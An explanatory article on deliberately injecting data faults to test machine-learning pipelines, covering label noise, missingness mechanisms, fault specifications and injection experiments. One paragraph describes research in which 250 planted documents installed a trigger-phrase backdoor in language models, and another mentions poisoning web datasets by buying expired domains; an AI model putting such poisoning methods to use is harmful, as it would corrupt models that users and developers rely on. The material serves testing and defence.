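# Emulating data faults and noisy or adversarial inputs to test machine-learning pipelines

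## What emulating data faults means

Emulating data faults means deliberately damaging data, in a known way and to a known extent, to learn how a machine-learning system behaves when its data are wrong. Chan, Narayanan and colleagues give a simple example in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*. They trained AlexNet, a common neural network for classifying images, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public set of more than 50,000 images of 43 kinds of road sign. They trained one model on a clean copy of the data and another on a copy in which they had given wrong labels to a random 30% of the images. When they tested both on an image of a 70 km/h speed-limit sign, the first model classified it correctly, but the second classified it as a right-curve sign. A self-driving car acting on the second model's output could slow suddenly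 and veer to the right.

Researchers call the model trained on clean data the golden model, and judge the damage by comparing the model trained on faulty data with it. A single image is not enough to judge how often such mistakes happen. The golden AlexNet misclassified about 13% of the test images, and two models trained on identical data can classify the same image differently because training usually starts from random values. In their main experiments, Chan and colleagues evaluated each configuration 20 times to reduce variation in the results.

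### Where wrong data enter

A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps from collected data to a model's predictions. *Software Framework for Data Fault Injection to Test Machine Learning Systems* (Nurminen, Halvari and colleagues) gives the usual order as data acquisition, cleaning, preprocessing, training and evaluation. Cleaning repairs or discards bad records. Preprocessing puts the rest into a form the model can accept, for instance by rescaling numbers or filling gaps. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. Evaluation then measures the model's performance on test data not used in training.

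Faults can enter data when it is collected. Sensor readings drift slowly away from the true value, dropped network connections leave gaps in a series of measurements, and text-recognition software misreads letters on scanned pages. Labelling adds more mistakes. Developers often give the work to paid crowd workers, and Chan and colleagues point out that even a panel of experts sometimes labels data incorrectly. If another model supplies the labels, its errors pass into the new dataset. The code for cleaning and preprocessing can then corrupt or delete a large part of the correct data.

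Some data faults come from people who never touch the model. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists renamed, retyped and dropped columns among the recurrent causes of pipeline failure, and the owners of the source data often make such changes without notice. According to the paper, the visible symptom usually appears several steps downstream of its cause. Attackers can also alter the data, because many large datasets consist of links to pages on the open web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites a finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million items, by buying expired internet domains that the collection still indexed.

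All this assumes a standard for what the data should have been. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between the intended and the actual representation of a real-world element in a database. If *t.a.v* is the value stored for attribute *a* of record *t*, and *M(t.a)* is the correct value, an error exists wherever *t.a.v* ≠ *M(t.a)*. One example is a salary of −65,000 for an employee who earns 65,000. The catalog covers 35 types, grouped as missing, incorrect or redundant data. It also includes patterns such as outliers, which it classes as indicators of error because a very high salary may be a typing mistake or may be correct. Nobody has a full list of the correct values for ordinary dirty data, but a tester who plants errors knows the correct values for those errors, which is much of the appeal of artificial faults.

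The effect of faulty data depends on whether they reach the pipeline before or after training. A faulty input to a deployed model can spoil the prediction for that input but does not change the model. Faulty training data change the model itself, and the effect lasts until someone retrains or repairs it. Security researchers call deliberate corruption of the training set data poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a finished model an adversarial input, which has been altered, within some limit, to produce a wrong output. Accidental faults can also occur at either stage. A drifting sensor may have contaminated last year's training data, or it may be feeding bad readings to a sound model today.

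### Fault injection and its neighbours

The practice of deliberately breaking systems to study the consequences comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust. In the 1970s, long before anyone did this to machine learning, engineers short-circuited connections on circuit boards and watched what the machine did. Later they bombarded chips with heavy ions, or wrote software that flipped bits in memory.

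*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) explains why engineers inject faults deliberately. A crash tends to destroy the evidence of its cause, a long delay may separate a fault from its visible effect, and engineers can rarely recreate the circumstances of a failure in a large system. Natural failures are also infrequent, so waiting for them is slow. Injection lets the engineer decide when and where a fault occurs and then trace its effects. The aims given in the paper include finding a system's weak points, observing its behaviour under faults, and checking how many errors its detection and recovery mechanisms catch.

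Hsueh and colleagues' description of a test set-up applies to data with few changes. An injector introduces faults from a library while a workload generator gives the target system tasks to run. A monitor tracks the run, and other components collect and analyse the results. For a machine-learning pipeline, the library holds rules for damaging data, the workload is a dataset and a prediction task, and the analysis compares the outcome with the golden model's. They also warned that injection is suitable only for studying emulated faults and does not yield measures such as the mean time between failures. Similarly, an experiment with 30% wrong labels can show how that level of error affects a pipeline, but not how often real datasets contain that many wrong labels.

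Dependable computing also has terms for the steps by which a fault affects a system. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a "failure" as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An "error" is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a "fault" is the cause of the error. In the traffic-sign case, the wrong labels are the fault, the badly fitted parameters are the error, and the right-curve answer is the failure. Many errors never lead to failures. A model with badly fitted parameters may still classify most signs correctly, so a tester who looks at only a few outputs can miss the error.

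Mutation testing resembles fault injection, but its purpose is to grade a program's tests. The tester plants a small bug in each of many copies of the program and counts how many the existing tests expose. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) contrasts this with fault injection, which examines how the system itself detects, contains and propagates a fault. The two are easy to confuse because, as Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues explain, fault injectors adopted the technique of altering code from mutation testing.

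Data faults are also distinct from faults in the hardware and software that process the data. Narayanan built a separate tool for each in *Fault injection in Machine Learning applications*. TensorFI injects hardware and software faults into programs that use TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. In tests on 12 applications, Narayanan found that flipped bits did more harm than other kinds of fault, and that faults in a network's early layers left it more vulnerable. The second tool, TensorFlow Data Mutator, injects faults into the dataset and leaves the program unchanged. When only the data are faulty, the hardware computes correctly and the model code does what its programmer intended, so replacing the processor or debugging the code will not fix the problem.

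The line between data faults and code faults is less clear in preprocessing. A bug that silently deletes every tenth record is in the code, but it reaches the model as missing data. For emulation, it is practical to classify faults by where the damage ends up. Chan and colleagues do roughly this when they use deleted and mislabelled records to represent both human mistakes and defects in software libraries. Sources also differ on whether adversarial inputs count as data faults. Narayanan includes them, alongside labelling errors and noise, while Chan and colleagues, who include Narayanan, call their random training faults "fundamentally different" from adversarial learning. Both positions are reasonable, because adversarial data may enter the pipeline the same way as other faulty data, but an attacker chooses it for a purpose.

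### Random, structured and adversarial damage

How records become wrong matters as much as how many are wrong. Random damage affects records purely by chance, as in the traffic-sign experiment, where every image had the same probability of receiving a wrong label. Structured damage follows a rule that depends on the data, so the errors are concentrated in particular groups. In adversarial damage, an opponent chooses which records to change, or how to change them, based on the effect this will have.

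*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a lending dataset as an example of structured damage. The repayment outcome is missing with 95% probability for minority applicants whom the lender rejected, and is never missing for anyone else. This pattern can arise without anyone intending it. A more complicated example comes from policing, where the places officers patrol determine which crimes are recorded, and the records may also contain labelling errors that vary by demographic group.

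Some evidence suggests that such patterns are normal in data. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 columns containing gaps, and tried to predict which cells would be empty from the other columns. For 91% of the columns, the prediction reached an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 means no false alarms and no missed gaps. If the gaps had fallen at random, the other columns would not have helped predict them. Some of the gaps may not be mistakes, since a cell can be blank because the question did not apply to that person. Still, the result suggests that deleting values uniformly at random poorly imitates how values go missing, at least in tables of this kind.

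Noise and attacks must be distinguished carefully because theorists have long studied noise that involves an adversary. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) separates the two by how the target examples are chosen. Under noise, chance decides, as each example arises, whether an adversary can tamper with it, and there is no fixed budget. Under poisoning, as the paper uses the term, the adversary has a budget and may choose which examples to tamper with.

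The same fault rate can do different amounts of harm depending on which records are affected. Suppose a lender holds 1,000 records, each labeled "repaid" or "defaulted", and 10% of the labels are wrong. One district accounts for 100 of the records. If the 100 wrong labels are distributed at random, about 10 of them belong to that district, and the model can still learn roughly the right pattern from the 90 correct ones. If all 100 belong to that district, the model learns the reverse of the truth about the borrowers who live there.

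Zhu and colleagues compared random errors, poisoning attacks and structured errors on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They corrupted the training rows, ran an automatic cleaning method on them and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 10% of the rows corrupted, the worst of 100 random attempts gave an AUC of 0.85. Two published poisoning attacks gave 0.83 and 0.79, and the most harmful structured pattern found by SAVAGE, the researchers' search program, gave 0.58. At 50% corruption, the worst random attempt still gave 0.85, while the poisoning attacks and the structured pattern all gave AUCs below 0.5.

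The three kinds of damage may rank differently in other cases. The structured pattern was the worst that a deliberate search found, and an ordinary structured fault may be far milder. Zhu and colleagues also observe that existing poisoning attacks mostly target unstructured data such as images and tend to modify randomly chosen points, so they miss opportunities that tabular data about people offers. Random damage can also be severe, as the misread speed limit shows. It is safer to conclude that a percentage alone is a poor guide to the harm to expect, and that a pipeline that withstands random gaps has passed only an easy test.

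The AI company Anthropic, with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted 250 malicious documents in the training text of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but they installed a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The models otherwise behaved normally. Planting 100 documents did not work reliably. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports further experiments in which success depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training, not their share of the data. The backdoor behaviour was simple, and Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. A tester who injected random errors at the same rate would very probably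 see no effect, and an ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor because it would not contain the phrase.

### What a tester can find out

Emulating data faults is useful largely because it shows how much bad data a system can tolerate. A tester gradually increases the amount of a fault until performance begins to fall. The result helps developers decide how much data cleaning is worthwhile. Nurminen and colleagues report from earlier work that unnecessary cleaning wastes effort and that cleaning can even make a model worse. Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and developers can hardly argue that a system meets this requirement without knowing how bad data affect it.

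Emulating faults can also help developers choose between models. Chan and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on clean data were not necessarily more resilient to faulty training data, and that several different networks voting together generally held up at least as well as the best single one. The ranking of models can also change with the fault. When Nurminen and colleagues used their tool dpEmu to degrade images for four object detectors, the ranking stayed the same under blur, rain and snow but changed as the resolution fell. Developers therefore need some idea of which faults will occur in use before they compare how well the models cope.

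Deciding in advance whether to train on clean or faulty data is harder. Faults are rare in most collected data, so a model may see few of them before deployment, but engineers often know that a sensor will drift or a connection will drop. They can inject those faults into the training set and compare the resulting model with one trained on clean data. They should test both models on clean and faulty inputs, because training on faulty data may reduce accuracy on clean data.

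## How to specify a data fault

A usable fault model specifies at least four things: the fault type (how a value is wrong), the error mechanism (the rule that decides which records or cells go wrong), the fault rate (what share of them go wrong) and the severity (how far each affected value moves). An instruction such as "corrupt 10% of the incomes" gives the rate but leaves the other three open. One tester might follow it by blanking out every tenth income and another by multiplying the highest 10% of incomes by ten, and nobody could sensibly compare their results.

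Separating these parts lets a tester change one while keeping the others fixed. For example, in tab_err, a Python library for adding errors to tables, the error mechanism produces a mask with the same shape as the table to mark which cells to alter, and the error type determines how they are altered. A tester can use the same mask to blank the cells in one run and convert them to the wrong unit in the next. Any difference in results beyond the usual variation between training runs then comes from the error type.

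Severity is easy to overlook because tools use the same word for errors of very different sizes. When tab_err creates an outlier at its default setting, it moves the value away from the mean by half the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of a column's values. In a bell-shaped column, an average value would end up about 0.67 standard deviations from the mean, where it would not stand out. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) describes another library, PuckTrick, which creates outliers of three to five standard deviations.

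A blank cell has no severity, but missing values vary in form. Bhadauria and colleagues distinguish explicit gaps from disguised ones, where someone has typed "Unknown" or −99 because the form required an entry. Most pipelines treat an empty cell as missing, but they may process −99 as an actual income.

### Mislabelled, repeated and removed records

Chan and colleagues define three fault types for a labelled dataset of *d* records, in which record *i* has input *Xᵢ* and label *Yᵢ*. One parameter, the amount, sets the fault rate. Their injector multiplies *d* by the amount to get the number of faulty records, *f*, and draws that many record numbers uniformly at random. If *I* is the set of numbers drawn, the definitions are:

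- **Mislabelling:** the inputs stay the same, and the new labels *Y′* satisfy *Y′ᵢ* ≠ *Yᵢ* for every *i* in *I* and *Y′ᵢ* = *Yᵢ* for every other record. The dataset still has *d* records.
- **Repetition:** all the original records stay, and the injector appends a copy of each record in *I*, with its label. The dataset grows to *d* + *f* records.
- **Removal:** the records in *I* disappear with their labels, and the rest stay unchanged. The dataset shrinks to *d* − *f* records.

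The road-sign benchmark has 39,209 training images. A fault amount of 30% therefore means mislabelling about 11,763 of them, repeating that many to make a training set of about 50,972, or removing that many to leave about 27,446.

A higher amount normally causes more damage, but Chan and colleagues point out that repetition can be an exception. If the injector repeats 99% of the records, the model sees almost the whole dataset twice and learns much the same thing as it would from the original. If it repeats 10%, those records get extra weight in training, and the model may overfit them, learning their peculiarities instead of the general pattern.

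If 100 records in a dataset of 1,000 are each repeated once, they fill 200 of the resulting 1,100 rows, and their share of the training data rises from 10% to 18.2%. Repeating 990 records raises their share only from 99% to 99.5%. In general, repeating a fraction *a* of the records increases their share by *a*(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*). This increase peaks at about 17 percentage points, when *a* is about 41%, and then falls towards zero. How much a given increase harms a model also depends on the model and on which records the injector repeats.

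### Three models of label noise

Chan and colleagues' definition of mislabelling requires only that the new label be wrong. With 43 kinds of road sign, each sign has 42 possible wrong labels. Models of label noise specify how to choose among them.

The simplest form of label noise is uniform noise, which many researchers call symmetric. Every label has the same probability *η* of being wrong, and all the wrong labels are equally likely. With *K* classes, each wrong label has probability *η*/(*K* − 1). For example, with 43 classes of road sign and a fault rate of 30%, each of the 42 wrong labels has a probability of about 0.7%. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) gives this formula but describes the replacement as a random choice from all the classes, including the true one. That choice sometimes returns the correct label, so the actual fault rate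 is lower than the nominal rate. With two classes, a nominal rate of 30% would make only 15% of the labels wrong.

Annotators confuse some classes far more often than others. Class-dependent noise represents this with a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true label. The invented matrix below describes annotators who often mix up two speed-limit signs but never mislabel a stop sign.

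| True label | Recorded as 30 km/h | Recorded as 80 km/h | Recorded as stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 80 km/h | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Stop | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The overall fault rate depends on both the matrix and how common each class is. Suppose there are 500 signs for 30 km/h, 300 for 80 km/h and 200 stop signs. On average, 75 labels in the first group and 33 in the second will be wrong, or 10.8% of the total. Uniform noise at the same overall rate would mislabel about 22 of the stop signs, which this matrix leaves unchanged.

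Anyone who reuses a published matrix should check whether the true class is in the rows or the columns. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) puts it in the rows, as above, while *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts it in the columns. The probabilities for each true class must add up to 1, so summing the rows and columns usually shows which layout a matrix uses.

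A fixed transition matrix still applies the same error rates to every item in a class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to receive a wrong label than a clear one. Under instance-dependent noise, the matrix changes with the input *x*. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) writes each entry of this matrix as *Tᵢⱼ*(*x*), the probability that an item with true label *i* and input *x* receives label *j*.

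Instance-dependent noise is closer to how people make mistakes, but it is harder to specify because the tester needs a probability for every item. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* derives these probabilities from a model's predictions and its uncertainty about each image, but the images that confuse a model may not be the ones that confuse a radiologist. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* cites earlier work in which the simpler assumption that noise depends only on class worked well, even where the noise may have varied between items. That work concerns estimating and correcting noise, and an assumption good enough for correcting labels may produce noise too mild for a stress test.

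For tables, a tester can often write the dependence as a plain rule. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) defines several such rules for datasets with two classes. A label may flip with probability *p* only if a feature has a certain value, for example if a patient lives in poverty. The rule may require both of two conditions, such as poverty and old age, or either one. The probability may also change over time. In the linear version, it rises from a minimum to a maximum in proportion to a record's distance from a reference date. If the probability is 2% for today's loan records and 12% for records ten years old, it is 7% for records five years old.

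Jackson and colleagues focus mostly on what they call biased noise, in which the chance that a label flips depends on both a feature and the true class. In their diabetes example, clinicians may assume that a heavy patient has diabetes, so "no diabetes" becomes "diabetes" more often than the reverse.

With rules of this kind, a tester has to state what the fault rate is a percentage of. In the hypertension dataset that Jackson and colleagues use, 24.9% of the rows describe people in poverty, so flipping 30% of the labels in that group would make about 7.5% of all labels wrong. Two testers could therefore report the same experiment as "30% noise" and "7.5% noise".

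### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

Statisticians developed the theory of error mechanisms first for missing values. In 1976 Donald Rubin set out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused the gaps. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missingness. Let *M* be the pattern of gaps, *X*ₒ the visible values and *X*ₘ the missing values.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** the gaps are independent of the data, so P(*M* | *X*ₒ, *X*ₘ) = P(*M*).
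- **Missing at random (MAR):** the gaps may depend on visible values but, given those, not on the hidden ones, so P(*M* | *X*ₒ, *X*ₘ) = P(*M* | *X*ₒ).
- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the gaps depend on the hidden values even after the visible ones have been taken into account.

The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because the missing values can follow a strict rule as long as the rule depends only on observed data.

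An example shows why the distinction matters. Ten people earn 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 thousand a year, a mean of 55 thousand. Those earning 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 thousand are under 50 years old, and the other five are 50 or over. A tester deletes three of the incomes but keeps all the ages.

If the tester chooses the three at random, the expected mean of the remaining seven is still 55. The mean from a single draw may be off by several thousand, but the errors average out over many draws. If the tester deletes the three highest incomes, the remaining seven run from 10 to 70 and their mean is 40.

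Now suppose the deletion depends on the age column, and the tester deletes the values for three people picked at random from the five who are 50 or over. The five younger people still contribute 160 in total, and the two remaining older people contribute 78 each on average, so the expected mean is 316/7, or about 45.1. This estimate is also wrong, but an analyst who knows everyone's age can correct it. Half of the ten people are under 50, so the analyst averages the means of the two age groups, which gives an expected result of (32 + 78)/2 = 55.

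| Which three incomes go missing | Kind | Expected mean of the rest | Expected mean after adjusting for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three, at random | MCAR | 55 | 55 |
| Three at random among those aged 50 or over | MAR | 45.1 | 55 |
| The three highest | MNAR | 40 | 46 |

The same adjustment raises the MNAR estimate only from 40 to 46. The remaining older people earn 50 and 70 thousand, and nothing in the visible data indicates that the missing older people earned more. A larger dataset would not solve this. According to *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026), all estimators that assume MAR and nothing more converge on the same answer, whether or not the assumption holds. All three rows of the table have the same fault type, column and fault rate (30%). A pipeline that fills gaps using the other columns could pass a test with either of the first two mechanisms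 and fail with the third.

Definitions of MAR differ in a way that affects testers. Rubin's original condition concerned only the gaps that had occurred in one dataset. Most later authors require it to hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) calls these versions "realised" and "everywhere" MAR. Under the realised version, a table that happens to have no gaps is always MAR, whatever process was at work. A fault model is a rule that a tester applies many times, so the everywhere version suits it better. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), a paper on deleting values from complete data, adopts that version with repeated deletions in mind.

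Rubin's scheme also leaves out links between gaps in different columns, and *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness* (2023) extends it to cover them. For instance, if a laboratory loses a blood sample, all the results from that sample go missing together. Suppose each patient has one sample with five results, and the laboratory loses 10% of the samples. Then 10% of patients have gaps. If a tester instead deletes 10% of each column independently, about the same number of cells are empty, but about 41% of patients have at least one gap. A pipeline that discards incomplete records would therefore discard about four times as many patients in the tester's version.

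### From missing values to errors of every type

Rubin's scheme classifies the positions of the gaps, and the same classification works for wrong values. The developers of tab_err generalised it on this basis, so that a missing value is just one fault type among many. Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *CURED*, a paper on a web demonstrator that uses the library, give the three mechanisms as follows:

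- **Errors completely at random (ECAR)** are independent of the data.
- **Errors at random (EAR)** depend on another column.
- **Errors not at random (ENAR)** depend on the same column, which means on the affected value itself.

In the income example, a tester could multiply the three highest incomes by ten instead of deleting them. The mechanism would still be ENAR, but the mean would rise from 55 thousand to 298 thousand instead of falling to 40 thousand.

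Sources describe ENAR differently. Chandler and colleagues list it as "Same Column" in their summary table, but elsewhere in the paper they describe ENAR errors as dependent on unobserved other data. In the tab_err documentation, the errors can depend on other variables, on the incorrect data itself, or on both. The documentation's entry for EAR repeats the description of ECAR, apparently by mistake. In the statistical literature, MNAR usually just means "not MAR".

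These differences matter when a fault has more than one cause. In Zhu and colleagues' lending example, whether a repayment outcome is missing depends on both the applicant's demographic group and the outcome itself. Tab_err's documentation clearly covers that case, whereas "same column" covers only the dependence on the outcome. The wording also affects how people classify label noise. If ENAR means dependence on the same column, the class-dependent noise described above is ENAR, because a label's true value affects its chance of being recorded wrongly. A tester should therefore write out the rule in full and use the abbreviation only as a heading.

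### PuckTrick's error model

In Maurino's error model for PuckTrick, a complete specification is a single expression, **E** = (**D**, *ε*, *σ*, *ρ*, *p*, *φ*). The example in the table below uses columns from the paper's credit-risk data, but the fault is invented.

| Symbol | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | The table to damage | Loan applications |
| *ε* | The type of error | Missing values |
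| *σ* | The columns to change together | Income |
| *ρ* | The conditions that select rows | Age below 25 |
| *p* | The percentage of the selected rows to change | 40% |
| *φ* | Whether to start afresh ("new") or add to earlier damage ("extended") | New |

Maurino calls this a six-part model but also defines a seventh symbol, *η*, for the probability distribution used to insert the errors. Anyone reusing the model should record *η* as well, because the other six do not determine it. Severity has no symbol and is part of the error type, as in the outliers of three to five standard deviations.

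The mechanism depends mainly on *ρ*. With the condition "age below 25", whether an income is missing depends on another column. Changing only the condition to "income above 100,000" makes it depend on the income itself. Because *p* applies only to the selected rows, the fault rate for the whole table is usually lower than *p*. If 15% of the applicants are under 25, the example deletes 6% of all incomes.

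Maurino's own five specifications cover wrong labels, duplicates, missing values, noise and outliers, at rates of 30% and 50%. In all five, *ρ* is the whole table, so the faults do not target any group of borrowers. For wrong labels, the 30% version is "new" and the 50% version is "extended", so the second dataset keeps the errors of the first and adds more. This is a sensible way to compare fault rates, because if the tester drew a fresh set of errors at each rate, part of the difference in results would come from which records the tester happened to pick.

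### How to choose a realistic specification

The best starting point is a known cause. If a supplier once sent monthly salaries in a column meant for yearly ones, the type is a wrong unit, the severity is a factor of 12, and the mechanism is whatever distinguishes that supplier's records. An audit can estimate the fault rate. If a tester checks 400 randomly chosen records against the original documents and finds 20 errors, the rate is probably between about 3% and 7%, so it makes sense to test both ends of that range.

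When the cause of a data fault is undocumented, published research can suggest one. Jackson and colleagues used empirical studies of how age, race, poverty, veteran status and high body mass affect records to choose the groups for their biased noise. Such studies can justify the choice of groups, but they do not establish how often labels in a particular dataset are wrong.

The data offer some clues to why values are missing. Zhu and colleagues, for example, could predict the gaps in 91% of incomplete census columns from other columns. But they measured success by F1 score, which easily exceeds 0.9 when a column is nearly empty. A program that always guessed "missing" would score about 0.95 on a column with 90% of its values missing. And although successful prediction is evidence against MCAR, it does not distinguish MAR from MNAR, because whether a value is missing might also depend on the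 value itself.

Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *MechDetect*, tried to identify the mechanism automatically. Their algorithm, also called MechDetect, takes a table and an error mask for one column. It trains a classifier to predict the mask under three conditions:

1. The classifier sees the whole table.
2. The classifier sees the whole table, but the algorithm has shuffled the mask at random, which destroys any real connection with the data.
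3. The classifier sees every column except the one with the errors.

Each condition yields ten scores from different splits of the data. If the classifier does no better with the real mask than with the shuffled one, MechDetect classifies the errors as completely at random. If the classifier does better, MechDetect tests whether leaving out the affected column lowers the scores. A clear drop suggests that the column's own values influenced where the errors fell, so the errors are classified as MNAR, and otherwise as MAR. Both comparisons use the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another.

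Jung and colleagues tested MechDetect by deleting values from 101 complete datasets by known mechanisms, at fault rates from 10% to 90%. It identified the correct mechanism 89% of the time on average. At a fault rate of 50%, its median accuracy was 100% for values missing at random (MAR), about 95% for values missing completely at random (MCAR) and about 86% for values missing not at random (MNAR). Chandler and colleagues later tested it on other fault types, such as typing errors and wrong units. Accuracy stayed above 90% for errors that occurred completely at random (ECAR) or at random (EAR). For errors that occurred not at random (ENAR), it was only 73% in numeric columns and 71% in categorical ones.

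The weakness with ENAR arises because columns in real tables often contain overlapping information. If job title and age largely determine income, the classifier can do without the income column, and an error that depends on income appears to depend on the other two. The tester would then stress-test the pipeline with a milder fault than the real one.

MechDetect also needs the correct values of the affected column, which the owner of a table with real gaps seldom has. When Jung and colleagues gave it only the damaged tables, its median accuracy on MCAR gaps fell to about zero. The classifier used the blank cells in its input to predict the mask, so random gaps seemed to depend on the data. Errors other than gaps leave no blank cells to reveal their position, but someone still has to find these errors before using MechDetect to explain them.

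A better algorithm could not entirely remove this obstacle. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Rubin's MAR condition as untestable. In the income example, we cannot tell from the seven remaining incomes whether the missing three were high or low. Someone would have to recover some of the missing values, for instance by telephoning a sample of the people who left the question blank. MechDetect could then analyse that sample. Without such a check, a tester should run the same fault type at the same rate under all three mechanisms and report how much the results differ. The tester can also search for the most damaging plausible mechanism, as Zhu and colleagues do with SAVAGE.

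A different approach is to imitate real errors without stating a rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, argued that rule-based generators produce mistakes nobody would make. In their example, the generator BART changes the film title "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and a running time of "142 min" to "142 mix". Their system, TableEG, replaces the title with that of another real film, "The Truman Show", and changes the running time to "521 min".

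Liu and colleagues built TableEG by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 12 real datasets with known errors. They trained it to detect and correct errors as well as create them, so that it would learn how real errors relate to the rest of a table. The user supplies a clean table, a fault rate and the desired mix of error types. Because the whole table would not fit into the model's input, TableEG works through small samples, proposing one wrong value at a time until it reaches the target.

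Liu and colleagues compared the generated errors with real ones in several ways. TableEG averaged 78% on a measure of how closely the errors resembled real mistakes, against 49% for BART and 50% for GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model without the extra training. This measure may favor TableEG because it uses TableEG's own internal representation of text. On a separate measure of whether the errors fell in the right columns, TableEG scored 82 out of 100 for a table of flights but only 40 for a table of beers, although its training data drew on both tables. BART and GPT-3.5 scored lower on both tables.

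The most useful check is whether an error-detection program finds artificial and real errors equally easily. On the flights data, the detector Raha had a precision (the share of reported errors that were actually errors) of 92% for artificial errors and 90% for real ones. On a marketing survey, its precision was 74% for artificial errors but only 43% for real ones, so a tester who used only the artificial errors would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

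TableEG needs examples of real errors with their corrections, which are hard to collect, and its performance on the beer and marketing data shows that such examples do not guarantee realistic output. The user chooses how many errors of each type to create, but the model selects which cells to damage, and the error mechanism is left unstated. TableEG suits someone who wants a realistic test for a data-cleaning program. It is less suitable for finding out why a pipeline fails, because the tester cannot vary the mechanism while keeping everything else the same.

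## How to run an injection experiment and measure the damage

An injection experiment compares two runs of the same pipeline, one on clean data and one on data with a specified fault. The usual order of work is:

1. Save an untouched copy of the data and split it into training and test sets.
2. Train the golden model on the clean training set and record its answer for every test input.
3. Choose the injection point, meaning the stage of the pipeline and the part of the data where the faults enter.
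4. Inject the faults, and record the random seed and which records or cells changed.
5. Rerun every later stage, including cleaning, preprocessing and training.
6. Compare the results with the golden model's on the same test inputs.
7. Go back to the clean copy and repeat with new random seeds.
8. Repeat at other fault rates and severities.

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so anyone who reuses it gets the same draw.

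Starting each run from the clean copy keeps faults from accumulating. The web demonstrator by Chandler and colleagues has a button that restores the original table. The tester has to split the data into training and test sets before injecting faults, because some faults otherwise leak information between the sets. If a tester duplicates a record and then randomly assigns 80% of the rows to training, there is a 32% chance that one copy lands in each set. The model can then get the test copy right by memorising the training copy.

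The "clean" copy usually contains some errors. For *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (2022), Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues had to clean several datasets by hand before damaging them. If 5% of the labels in a two-class dataset are already wrong and a tester flips a random 10%, about 14% end up wrong, because a few of the flips correct old mistakes. The experiment then measures the effect of raising the share of wrong labels from 5% to 14%.

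Testers who inject errors know which cells are wrong, which they seldom know when the data are already dirty. *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) injects errors of known type and rate for this reason, then checks its conclusions on three naturally dirty datasets. That check is a sensible addition to any injection study.

### Choosing the injection point

Faults injected into raw data pass through cleaning and preprocessing before they reach the model. These steps remove some faults and spread others to more records. Suppose the incomes in a training set run from 20 to 120 thousand, and preprocessing rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. An income of 70 thousand becomes 0.5. If an extra zero turns one income of 120 thousand into 1.2 million before rescaling, the 70 thousand becomes about 0.04, and all the other incomes end up below 0.1.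 If the tester injects the same mistake after rescaling, the other records keep their values.

Injecting faults into the raw data tests the whole pipeline, while injecting them after preprocessing tests only the learning algorithm. Doing both helps locate a weakness. If a fault does great harm when injected after preprocessing but little when injected into the raw data, the cleaning step is probably catching it.

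The tester must also decide whether to damage the training data, the test data or both.

| Where the faults go | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|
| Training data only | Lasting harm to the model, under clean test conditions |
| Test inputs only | How a soundly trained model copes with bad inputs |
| Training data and test inputs | How a pipeline copes with a fault present before and after deployment |
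| Test labels | How far a faulty test set misstates performance |

Maurino chose the first arrangement for the credit-risk experiments because clean test data isolate the effect of the training faults. Budach and colleagues ran the first three arrangements and found that the choice of arrangement can change the conclusion. When they replaced values in classification datasets with placeholders, such as −1 for an age, damaging only the training set usually lowered performance slightly. Damaging only the test set in the same way lowered performance much faster, eventually below that of a program that always guesses the most common class. Models trained on data with placeholders handled them better in testing.

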